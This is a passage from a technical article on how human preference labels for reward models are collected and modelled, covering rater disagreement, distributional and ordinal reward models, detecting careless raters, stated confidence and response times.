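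Vote shares have the same problem when the raters are unanimous. Five matching votes give a share of 100%, but they don't prove that everyone would agree. A standard correction adds one imaginary vote for each response before calculating the share.

| Votes | Best gap with a majority label | Best gap with every vote | Best gap with one vote added to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.29 |
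| 4 to 1 | No limit | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 5 to 0 | No limit | No limit | 1.79 |

A reward model can't set these gaps separately for each comparison, though. It has to predict from the text whether a new pair of responses will divide people, and training on every vote did little to improve that prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's confidence fell on HelpSteer2, as it had on MultiPref, whether or not raters agreed on a winner. The average probability for the favored response fell from 75 to 72 percent when there was an agreed winner, and from 67 to 63 percent when most raters had declared a tie.

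### Predicting which comparisons divide people

Another of their reward models predicts a helpfulness score for each response on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Trained on combined labels, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 points on diverging comparisons, and 1.34 points when raters had strongly preferred opposite responses. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favor one response almost as strongly when raters are sharply divided as when they agree.

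Zhang and colleagues therefore built reward models that predict a spread of opinion. In the first version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, as if raters' scores followed a bell curve. The difference between responses A and B then has a mean of μA - μB and a variance of

σA² + σB² - 2ρσAσB

Here ρ accounts for raters judging similar responses alike, and it is larger when more raters declared a tie. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of votes resemble the actual shares.

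The next table shows why the spread matters. In both rows, A scores half a point higher on average, so an ordinary reward model would treat the two comparisons alike.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Strongly prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Tie | Slightly prefer B | Strongly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

The second version drops the bell curve and predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 give zero.

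The researchers tested these models with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly drawn, strongly divided comparison as more divisive than a randomly drawn comparison from the rest. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap in scores as a sign of a divided comparison.

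| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, a large public model | 0.494 | Not tested |
| Nemotron, a large public model | 0.400 | Not tested |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | Not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the Bradley-Terry models by about 0.16 on each dataset. On MultiPref, it was also about as accurate, matching raters' choices 66.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.3 percent for Bradley-Terry with majority labels. On HelpSteer2, the model that was best at finding divided comparisons was about two points less accurate than Bradley-Terry.

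The improvement is smaller when measured from 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. Some of the ordinary models did worse than guessing because their gaps were often larger on divided comparisons than on others. Reversing the rule, so that a large gap counts as a sign of division, would have given Nemotron an AUROC of 0.60 on MultiPref, close to the 0.615 of the model built for the purpose.

A model with an AUROC of 0.648 would also be a rough filter. Suppose 15 percent of comparisons are strongly divided, as in HelpSteer2, and the model's divisiveness scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the divided comparisons and one for the rest. If a developer flagged the tenth of comparisons with the highest scores, about 30 percent of those flagged would be divided, twice the base rate, and the rest would be false alarms.

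A result above 0.5 is still evidence against one version of the error explanation, in which disagreement comes only from slips that are equally likely on every comparison. Nothing in the text would predict such slips. But predictable disagreement doesn't have to reflect differences in taste, because raters also make more mistakes on difficult comparisons.

#### Automatic judges on contested comparisons

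Language models that act as judges pick a winner about as often when human raters disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, the judge tested by Zhang and colleagues picked a winner in 73.8 percent of comparisons where raters disagreed about which response was better and 73.1 percent of those where they agreed. When raters were divided between a response that complied with a potentially harmful request and one that refused, the judge favored the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

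This affects which models score well in tests. The researchers used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests for which a language model judges the responses. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. On six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost on five of the six.

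### When both responses are acceptable

Some disagreements may come from forcing people to choose between two responses they would be happy with. Chua and colleagues let their Malaysian participants accept as many of the three responses as they liked, and participants accepted more than one 70 percent of the time. One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits. If those two had been forced to choose, they might have disagreed without either being mistaken or having a strong preference.

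Some raters might change their choice from day to day when forced to pick the better of two responses, but say every time that both are acceptable. Classing them as having no preference would be correct for the choice but would leave out this stable judgment. A developer can find such cases by asking raters whether each response is acceptable as well as which is better.

The study doesn't establish how common they are, because independent judgments at the same overall acceptance rate would produce about as many prompts with two majority-supported responses. The result is similar under a stricter standard. All three participants accepted at least two responses on 21.5 percent of prompts, compared with about 18 percent expected from independent judgments.

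Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner makes the first response look dominant. It won 57 prompts, against 36 for the second and 14 for the third, although the three had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73). But 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner. If the three responses were equally acceptable and every tie went to whichever tied response was listed first, they would win about 56, 31 and 19 prompts, so most of the first response's lead could come from the tie-breaking rule.

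### Inconsistent ratings of single items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for missing preferences in two datasets. Raters scored chatbot responses in PRISM, and raters in PluriHarms scored the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, which may be less stable than choices between items. A rater who scores two responses 60 and 70 on Monday and 80 and 90 on Tuesday has raised both scores by 20 points but would choose the same response on both days.

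The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain because the same paper reports a robustness check with 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 55 percent were inconsistent.

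Many of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM aren't repeats. Of the 136 pairs in the main analysis, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. A rater who gives different scores to different responses is doing the job properly. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, response and model.

In one of those 44 cases, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Judging from the content, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the cases to having no preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to misreading or confusion, and one to a real but unsettled view. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the first group because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. Carelessness could explain many of those scores equally well.

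The researchers selected the 44 cases because people had changed their minds in them, so the cases can't show how often that happens. Calculating repeat consistency would also require the number of identical items that received similar scores.

#### Rewording the question

Some prompts in PluriHarms make nearly the same request in different words. On three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, raters' scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. The rate was 5 percent for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24 percent for the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

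In the reactor pair, the average score was 15 points higher for one wording than for the other, so raters may have seen a difference in danger that the researcher who classified the pairs did not. Four other pairs are easier to interpret because one prompt in each was meant to be clearly worse, such as a more graphic request about cruelty to a cat. Raters put these in the wrong order by more than 15 points about 8 percent of the time.

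#### The 18.6 percent of changed classifications

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores:

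inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme/expected variance in a random set of the same size

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across themes. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are.

| Rater | Scores, from the mildest prompt to the worst | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 14 | 0.01 |
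| 2 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 800 | 0.80 |

Rater 2 looks much less consistent, even though both raters ordered the prompts correctly and each might repeat their own scores exactly next week. Raters can score worse on this measure because they distinguish mild cases from severe ones.

The raters with low ratios also scored more harshly, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward permissiveness among unstable raters. It could also mean that the measure tends to select people who rate everything on a sensitive theme as dangerous. In that case, filtering would remove a real minority with more permissive or more finely graded views, and some of the flipped verdicts would be worse than the originals.

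The researchers checked whether inconsistency was related to age, sex, race, income, politics and several other traits, and found little connection. The filter therefore probably wouldn't exclude any of those groups wholesale. But people can share a minority opinion without sharing a demographic profile, so the filter could still remove opinions.

The simulation also needs a baseline that uses random halves of the raters. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. With only five raters per draw, the verdict on some prompts near the dividing line would change even if the half were chosen at random. The changes due to inconsistency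 are those in excess of that random rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters in this way improves a reward model. But they found that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all of them.

### Repeated items and questions with known answers

A developer can look for careless raters without deciding which tastes are legitimate. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe each rater by η, the share of comparisons the rater judges carefully, and assume that the rater chooses at random on the rest. The usual way to estimate η is to have an expert rate some of the same comparisons, but a careful rater with different tastes will also disagree with the expert.

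The alternative is to show raters some of their own comparisons again. If δ is the probability that a careful rater's second answer is effectively random, then

repeat consistency = 1/2 + η(1 - δ)/2

With a δ of 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats 95 percent of their answers, one who is careful 80 percent of the time repeats 86 percent, and one who always tosses a coin repeats half.

Developers can also mix in comparisons whose answers they already know, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements. The answer should be highly certain, so that a careful rater almost never gets it wrong, and the question should look like ordinary work, so that a careless rater can't spot it and pay attention only then. They used a reward model to help select such questions, tested them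 on paid raters, and report that they revealed raters' behavior better than the traditional check, which instructs people to pick a particular option.

The table shows how many checks each method would need to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of mistaking either one for the other. The counts hold if careful raters choose the more popular response 70 percent of the time and get 98 percent of known-answer questions right, and if the expert always chooses the more popular response.

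| Method | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert | 70% | 66% | About 1,500 |
| Repeated comparisons, δ of 0.1 | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Questions with known answers | 98% | 88% | About 60 |

Liu and colleagues used real datasets and reached a similar conclusion about expert checks. Even under optimistic assumptions, three of the four datasets they examined would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater does 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert might have to redo up to half of them.

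Catching the worst raters takes far fewer checks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A rater who answers by coin toss has a 2 percent chance of matching 15 or more of 20 repeated answers, while one who is always careful will nearly always match that many. Twenty repeats are too few to identify a rater who is careful most of the time.

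Careless raters can also be perfectly consistent. A rater who always picks the first response will give the same answer each time a comparison is repeated, unless the developer reverses the order of the responses. A rater who always picks the longer response will be consistent even then, but will fail known-answer questions on which the shorter response is better.

Raters with minority tastes are unlikely to fail known-answer questions if the developer chooses comparisons on which taste hardly matters. But if a reward model picks the questions and has a common bias, such as favoring confident prose, a specialist could fail for noticing an error in the confident response. Passing also shows only that a rater was careful on an easy comparison, and close comparisons take more effort.

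#### The missing value of δ

Repeated comparisons are an efficient check only if careful raters usually give the same answer twice. Liu and colleagues argue that δ should be reasonably small, which assumes that most careful raters have steady preferences. If careful raters instead chose one response with 70 percent probability and the other with 30 percent, independently each time, they would repeat only 58 percent of their answers. That corresponds to a δ of 0.84, and the number of repeats needed to find the rater who is careful 80 percent of the time would rise from about 110 to about 10,000.

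Among the studies discussed so far, the closest to a measurement of repeat consistency is the 60 percent for Dsouza and Kovatchev's graduate students. But the students answered in two different formats, so the figure doesn't show how consistent raters are when they repeat an ordinary comparison.

A developer could estimate δ by giving the same raters both known-answer questions and repeated comparisons. Raters who get nearly every known-answer question right are probably careful, with an η close to 1, so their repeat consistency on ordinary comparisons would be about 1 - δ/2. If they repeated 85 percent of their choices, δ would be about 0.3.

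## Stated confidence and strength of preference

Most rating forms use one scale for both strength of preference and confidence. A rater who chooses "slightly better" may mean that the difference between the responses is small, or that they aren't sure which response is better. Ties are ambiguous too, because some raters use them for responses they judge equal and others use them when they can't decide.

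### Strength, confidence and ties

| Pair of responses | Difference in quality | Rater's confidence | Likely answer on a single scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical except for one typo | Small | High | Slightly better |
| Two dates for an obscure battle, one of them right, which the rater can't check | Large | Low | Slightly better |
| Two wordings of the same correct answer | None | High | Tie |
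| Two long proofs that the rater can't follow | Unknown | Low | Tie |

A single scale records the same grade for the typo and the battle. Nearly everyone would choose the version without the typo, so that label is reliable, though it concerns something trivial. The label for the battle concerns something important but is close to a random guess, so the developer should look for a rater who knows the answer.

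Raters in HelpSteer3 record how strongly they prefer a response, but their form has no tie option and no question about confidence. The form Zhang and Su used for drama scripts has a "hard to distinguish" option and a separate three-point confidence scale, but no question about how much better the chosen version is.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers who train only on which output the rater preferred, as Stiennon and colleagues did, give a hesitant choice as much weight as a firm one. They can change the loss in several ways to account for how firm the rater said each choice was.

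Meta's researchers tried a margin for Llama 2. If A is the chosen response, the loss becomes

loss = -log σ(rA - rB - m)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(-x)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Training treats the gap between the two scores as m points smaller than it is. If A already scores 2 points higher than B, the push to widen the gap is 0.12 without a margin, 0.27 with a margin of 1 and 0.73 with a margin of 3.

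A margin also exaggerates the gap when raters are divided. Suppose three in four labels favor A. Without a margin, the best gap is 1.1. If every rater says "slightly better", whichever side they choose, the best gap rises to 1.8, and if all say "significantly better", it rises to 3.7. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3.7 means 98 percent of people prefer A, so a developer can no longer read the scores as probabilities.

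For HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2024 dataset, NVIDIA's researchers multiplied the loss for each label by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. A "much better" label therefore counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. If all the labels for a pair of responses have the same strength, the weighting doesn't change which gap between their scores minimizes the loss. The weighting can change that gap when the strengths differ. For example, one person who finds response A much better cancels out three who find B slightly better.

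Afsharrad and colleagues also describe "soft labels", which they trace to a 2024 paper by Gunter and colleagues. Soft labels convert each grade into a probability that the chosen response is better, for example 0.95 for the strongest grade, then 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for weaker ones. As with vote shares, this makes the best gap finite, at 2.9 for a probability of 0.95 and 1.1 for 0.75. Soft labels therefore treat strength of preference as confidence. This works for the battle example, where a hesitant rater might be wrong, but not for the typo example, where nearly everyone would make the same choice.

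### The ordinal model

Developers choose these margins, weights and probabilities by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn how large a gap each grade represents. Their model divides the possible gaps into bands, one for each grade, separated by thresholds. If t is the threshold at the top of a grade's band, then

P(this grade or a lower one) = σ(t - gap)

The probability of a grade is the difference between this value at the top and bottom of its band. The table uses invented thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

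| Gap in favor of A | A much better | A better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 26% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 27% | 35% | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible. A "slightly better" label then pulls the gap towards the middle of its band, which is 1 in this example, so a gap of 2 would narrow.

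The next table compares the methods when A already scores 2 points higher. A positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it. The last two columns give the best gap if every rater chooses A with the same grade.

| Method | Push from "slightly better" | Push from "much better" | Best gap, all "slightly better" | Best gap, all "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.12 | 0.12 | No limit | No limit |
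| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | No limit | No limit |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.12 | 0.36 | No limit | No limit |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | -0.13 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Ordinal model | -0.44 | 0.73 | 1.0 | No limit |

When raters unanimously choose "slightly better", training with margins or weights still pushes the two scores apart without limit, though more slowly than for "much better". With soft labels or the ordinal model, a model can learn that the difference is small even when all raters agree on the winner.

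#### Results

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The best version of the ordinal model uses the same thresholds in both directions. It had the highest average score in seven of the 12 cases, and these are the averages over all 12:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinal, same thresholds in both directions | 71.1% |
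| Weight | 69.4% |
| Margin | 69.1% |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds in each direction | 67.6% |
| Soft label | 66.8% |

Ordinary variation between training runs could plausibly account for the 1.7-point lead over simple weights. The two ordinal versions differ only in whether six thresholds can vary separately or come in three matching pairs, yet their results differ by as much as eight points in one case. The main results tables give no margins of error. They also leave out the winner-only loss, so readers can't tell from them how much a developer gains by using strength at all.

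A separate test on RewardBench does include the winner-only loss, for one base model trained on HelpSteer2. The ordinal model made 282 errors and the winner-only model made 433. When wrong, the ordinal model favored the worse response by an average of 0.5 points, and the winner-only model by 3.8. Part of the difference in points probably comes from the scale of the scores, because Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the thresholds small, which tends to shrink the scores too. A fair comparison would divide the size of each model's errors by its typical gap between the scores of two responses.

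The ordinal model also predicts the grade itself. On 448 test comparisons, it was exactly right 29.7 percent of the time, within one grade 72.5 percent of the time, and off by 1.06 grades on average. Afsharrad and colleagues also took three reward models trained with the other methods, fitted thresholds to their scores afterwards, and got average errors of 1.73 to 2.67. They conclude that training scores and thresholds together finds structure that later fitting can't recover. But always guessing a tie, a grade of zero, would probably have done as well as the best of the three. The grades in HelpSteer2-Preference have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 1.72, so the average error of that guess is at most 1.72. The later fitting seems to have failed, which makes it a poor test of whether joint training is necessary.

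### A probability for ties

In the ordinal model, a tie has its own band around zero. If raters can choose only A, B or a tie, and the band runs from -t to t, the model reduces to a small change in the original Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = pA/(pA + θpB)

P(B preferred) = pB/(pB + θpA)

Here θ is exp(t), and the remaining probability is the probability of a tie. When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one. For two equally good responses, the probability of a tie is (θ - 1)/(θ + 1), which is 24 percent when t is 0.5.

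A model with a tie band learns more from a tie than the usual shortcuts do. If A scores 2 points higher than B and a rater declares a tie, dropping the comparison leaves the gap unchanged. Counting the tie as half a win for each side narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.38, while the model with a tie band narrows it with a gradient of 0.74.

The formula assumes that a tie means the responses are about equal. Afsharrad and colleagues define their middle grade to cover both roughly equal responses and cases where the rater is unsure. If raters gave that grade to the two proofs that nobody could follow, the formula would pull the proofs' scores together, even if one proof is correct and the other is nonsense.

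In HelpSteer3 the middle grade has yet another meaning. Raters can't choose zero, so every zero comes from rounding the average of the three ratings that Wang and colleagues kept. Under the two-point limit they applied, raters who chose different winners can remain only if all their ratings are -1 or +1. Those averages always round to zero, and the average of three ratings on the same side never does. Every zero is therefore a split vote, so an ordinal model trained on these labels learns which comparisons mildly divide raters rather than which responses are equal.

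A single threshold also can't fit every rater. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some experts never declared a tie and one declared ties in 25.7 percent of comparisons. For evenly matched responses, that range corresponds to thresholds from 0 to about 0.53. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, and the paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. The lower agreement could also be partly because a rater who declares many ties provides less information for ranking the items.

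### Whether strong preferences make better labels

The most direct evidence comes from people who judged the same comparisons twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten of them repeated some of their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

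| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41% to 77% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 61% to 87% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68% | 57% to 79% |

Stronger preferences were more stable, as one would expect, but the difference of 15 points has a margin of error of 22 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The form also allowed "about the same", which can't count as a match and which participants chose in 18 percent of the judgments that the researchers kept. If people chose it that often on the second occasion and otherwise answered at random, only 41 percent of their choices would match, so even the slight preferences probably contained some information.

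The researchers used the retest to justify training their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons. They kept 291 of the 673 comparisons that had a winner and discarded the other 57 percent because of a difference that could be due to chance. The model predicted people's choices 72.8 percent of the time, but this figure covers only comparisons where people felt strongly. Training a second model on the slight preferences as well, and testing both models on the same comparisons, would show whether discarding them helped.

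The overall figure of 68 percent also helps estimate the missing value of δ, the probability that a careful rater's second answer is effectively random. If all ten people were careful, δ would be 0.64. That is probably too high, because someone can move from a slight preference to "about the same" without answering at random. If δ were that high, a developer would need about 1,900 repeated comparisons to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80 percent of the time, compared with 110 if δ were 0.1.

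Raters with stable preferences can still disagree, as the strongly divided comparisons in HelpSteer2 show. Strength may also predict agreement mostly because raters give stronger grades when one response is obviously better, and they agree more on such comparisons whatever grade they give. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), for example, experts judging long answers to research questions agreed much more when the systems clearly differed in quality.

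#### Raters who use the scale differently

A grade also depends on the rater's habits. In HelpSteer3, raters for general, science and code prompts most often chose the grade "better" for one of the two responses, while the combined grades for multilingual prompts were most often close to zero. A different vendor supplied the multilingual raters, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained people to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts might have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the models. A developer who weights comparisons by strength would give the multilingual ones less influence in either case, but this is justified only if the differences between the models were in fact smaller.

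People can differ widely when they rate single items. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people scored the same output from eight systems, and their average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, so they agreed hardly more than they would by chance. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent across raters.

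If raters used "much better" that unevenly, weights of 1 and 3 would give the most emphatic rater 2.2 times as much influence per comparison as the most cautious one. Learned thresholds don't solve this, because they are the same for everyone. Afsharrad and colleagues found that moving the grades by one level barely changed the reward model's accuracy, but that shift was the same for every rater, which is easier to handle than differences between raters. A developer could rank each rater's grades against that rater's other grades, so that "much better" counts for less from someone who uses it often. This needs many ratings from each person, and it would wrongly discount the grades of a rater who happened to get many comparisons with an obvious winner.

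### Whether confident raters are right

Testing confidence properly requires known answers, which few preference datasets have. *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) provides them for pictures of animals that are easy to confuse, such as jaguars and leopards. Twenty student assistants labeled about 10,500 images, with around five students per image. They set a slider for each of 15 animals to show how likely it was to be the right one, and the share a student gave to their top choice serves as a measure of confidence. The students were right 67 percent of the time.

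Across the whole group, more confident answers were more often correct, although students overestimated their accuracy when they were very sure. For some students accuracy rose steadily with confidence, while for others confidence was a very unreliable guide. Students also knew different subjects, with one good at insects and poor at squirrels and another the reverse. A student's confidence may therefore be useful on one subject and misleading on another.

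Herde and colleagues then used the slider values as weights in a vote and trained an image classifier on the result. The table shows how much this changed the classifier's accuracy compared with an ordinary majority vote.

| Labels per image | Labels chosen at random, or all labels | Wrong labels chosen where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.7 points | +9.0 points |
| 2 | +2.2 | +8.4 |
| Varying, 3 on average | +1.5 | +5.3 |
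| About 5 | +0.8 | Not applicable |

The large gains come from an artificial setup in which the researchers deliberately picked bad labels. With ordinary labels, confidence helped most when there were two per image. When two people disagree, the vote is tied, and choosing the more confident person's label is better than choosing at random if confident labels are more often correct. Five labels usually produce a clear majority, so confidence helps less.

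These results concern a question with one right answer, so they are weak evidence about preferences. A rater who confidently prefers a short answer about necklaces isn't wrong in the way a student can be wrong about whether an animal is a leopard. The closest parallel is a comparison that depends on a fact, where the risk is that a rater confidently believes a false claim. Even there, siding with the more confident rater can backfire, as it mostly did in the study of emotion ratings.

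Herde and colleagues also found that students who gave consistent answers to repeated images were more accurate, as were those who did well on a short wildlife quiz. This evidence is limited because only 20 people took part, but repeated items and questions with known answers at least don't depend on raters' opinions of themselves.

A developer could use questions with known answers to learn how far to trust each rater's confidence. The usual questions are too easy for this, because a careful rater will be sure of nearly all of them. The developer would need a fair number of difficult questions whose answers are certain. If a rater is right 70 percent of the time when unsure, the developer could estimate that rate only to within about 20 percentage points from 20 such questions.

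### Choosing comparisons for a second rating

Developers could also save money by buying extra ratings only where the first rater was unsure. Suppose raters are confident on 70 percent of comparisons and right on 90 percent of those, but right on only 70 percent of the rest, so that they are right on 84 percent overall. The developer sends each comparison the first rater was unsure about to a second rater, and asks a third only if the first two disagree.

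The benefit of getting extra ratings when the first rater is unsure depends on why that rater was unsure. If the comparison is hard, other raters will also be right 70 percent of the time. If the first rater didn't know the subject, other raters will be right 84 percent of the time, as usual. The table compares this rule with getting extra ratings for a random 30 percent of comparisons.

| Why raters are unsure | Comparisons that get extra ratings | Labels that are right | Ratings per comparison |
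|---|---|---|---|
| Either reason | None | 84.0% | 1.00 |
| The comparison is hard | Unsure ones | 86.5% | 1.43 |
| The comparison is hard | A random 30% | 86.3% | 1.38 |
| The rater lacks knowledge | Unsure ones | 89.8% | 1.41 |
| The rater lacks knowledge | A random 30% | 86.7% | 1.38 |

The rule has almost no advantage over choosing at random if low confidence only marks hard comparisons. It produces slightly more correct labels but also uses slightly more ratings. If low confidence instead marks gaps in the rater's knowledge, the rule roughly doubles the improvement from each extra rating. It should therefore work best for specialized prompts, especially if the developer sends those the rater is unsure about to someone with the relevant expertise. The rule can't catch confident mistakes, which make up 7 percent of all labels in this example.

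None of the studies discussed here tested this rule on preferences. Herde and colleagues' animal data would allow a first test, because each image has several labels and a known answer. A researcher could start with one label per image, add labels where the student who gave it was unsure, and compare the result with that of adding the same number of labels at random.

Zhang and Su collected 1,155 votes from five raters, with a confidence rating for each vote. If they release those ratings, other researchers could check whether confident votes match the other four raters' votes more often, and whether all five raters are unsure about the same comparisons. If they are, low confidence mostly marks hard comparisons, and a second rating from a similar person wouldn't help much.

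## Time spent on a comparison

Rating software can easily record how long each choice takes, without asking the rater another question. However, a quick choice doesn't reliably indicate a strong preference, because ratings can take equally long for very different reasons.

| What the rater did | Time | Quality of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Saw at once that one response was better | Short | Good |
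| Clicked without reading | Short | No better than a coin toss |
| Weighed two responses that were nearly equal | Long | Weak |
| Read two long responses, one clearly better | Long | Good |
| Looked up a disputed fact | Long | Good |
| Answered the phone halfway through | Long | Unaffected |

The two necklace responses total 409 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 100 seconds to finish both, but a rater who dislikes long answers might pick the short one within ten seconds and be just as sure of the choice.

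### The drift-diffusion model

In simple experiments, such as choosing between foods, people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough of it to decide. After time τ, the evidence is

E(τ) = μτ + noise

The drift rate μ is the difference in reward between response A and response B. The noise is a random walk that averages zero. The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches +a and B when it reaches -a. A more cautious rater has a larger a.

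Choices and times are linked in a simple way. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as -1. At the moment of choice the evidence is either +a or -a, so on average it equals a times the mean choice. It also equals μ times the mean time, because the noise averages out to zero. Setting the two equal gives

mean choice/mean time = μ/a

In the model, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(-2aμ)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2aμ. The mean choice is tanh(aμ), where tanh is a curve that rises from -1 to +1. The mean time is a × tanh(aμ)/μ. The table sets a to 1.

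| μ | Rater chooses A | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice/mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

The last column recovers μ in every row. For example, 0.462/0.924 is 0.5 and 0.964/0.482 is 2.

The time raters spend on a comparison helps to measure how strong a clear preference is, but it is nearly useless for telling a slight preference from none. As μ rises from 2 to 4, the share of raters who choose A barely changes, but the mean time halves. As μ rises from 0 to 0.5, the share who choose A rises from 50 to 73 percent, while the mean time falls by only 8 percent.

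Individual times also vary a lot. At a μ of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.74, almost as large as the mean. Even if raters followed the model exactly and needed no time to read, a rater would make a choice with a μ of 2 faster than one with a μ of 0.5 only about 71 percent of the time, and ordering the two by speed would be wrong the rest of the time.

### Learning rewards from choices and times

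Dividing the mean choice by the mean time requires many ratings of the same comparison, and most training sets have only one per comparison. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) address this in *Preference Learning with Response Time* by predicting the mean time from the content of the comparison. A simple method would treat that prediction as correct, so any error in it would carry over directly to the rewards.

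Their method first trains an ordinary reward model on the choices, to get a rough estimate r₀ of each reward difference. It then learns a better estimate r by minimizing

loss = (Y - (T - t) × r₀ - r × t)²

Y is the choice, T is the recorded time and t is the predicted mean time, with a set to 1. On average, the best value is

r = (mean choice - (mean time - t) × r₀)/t

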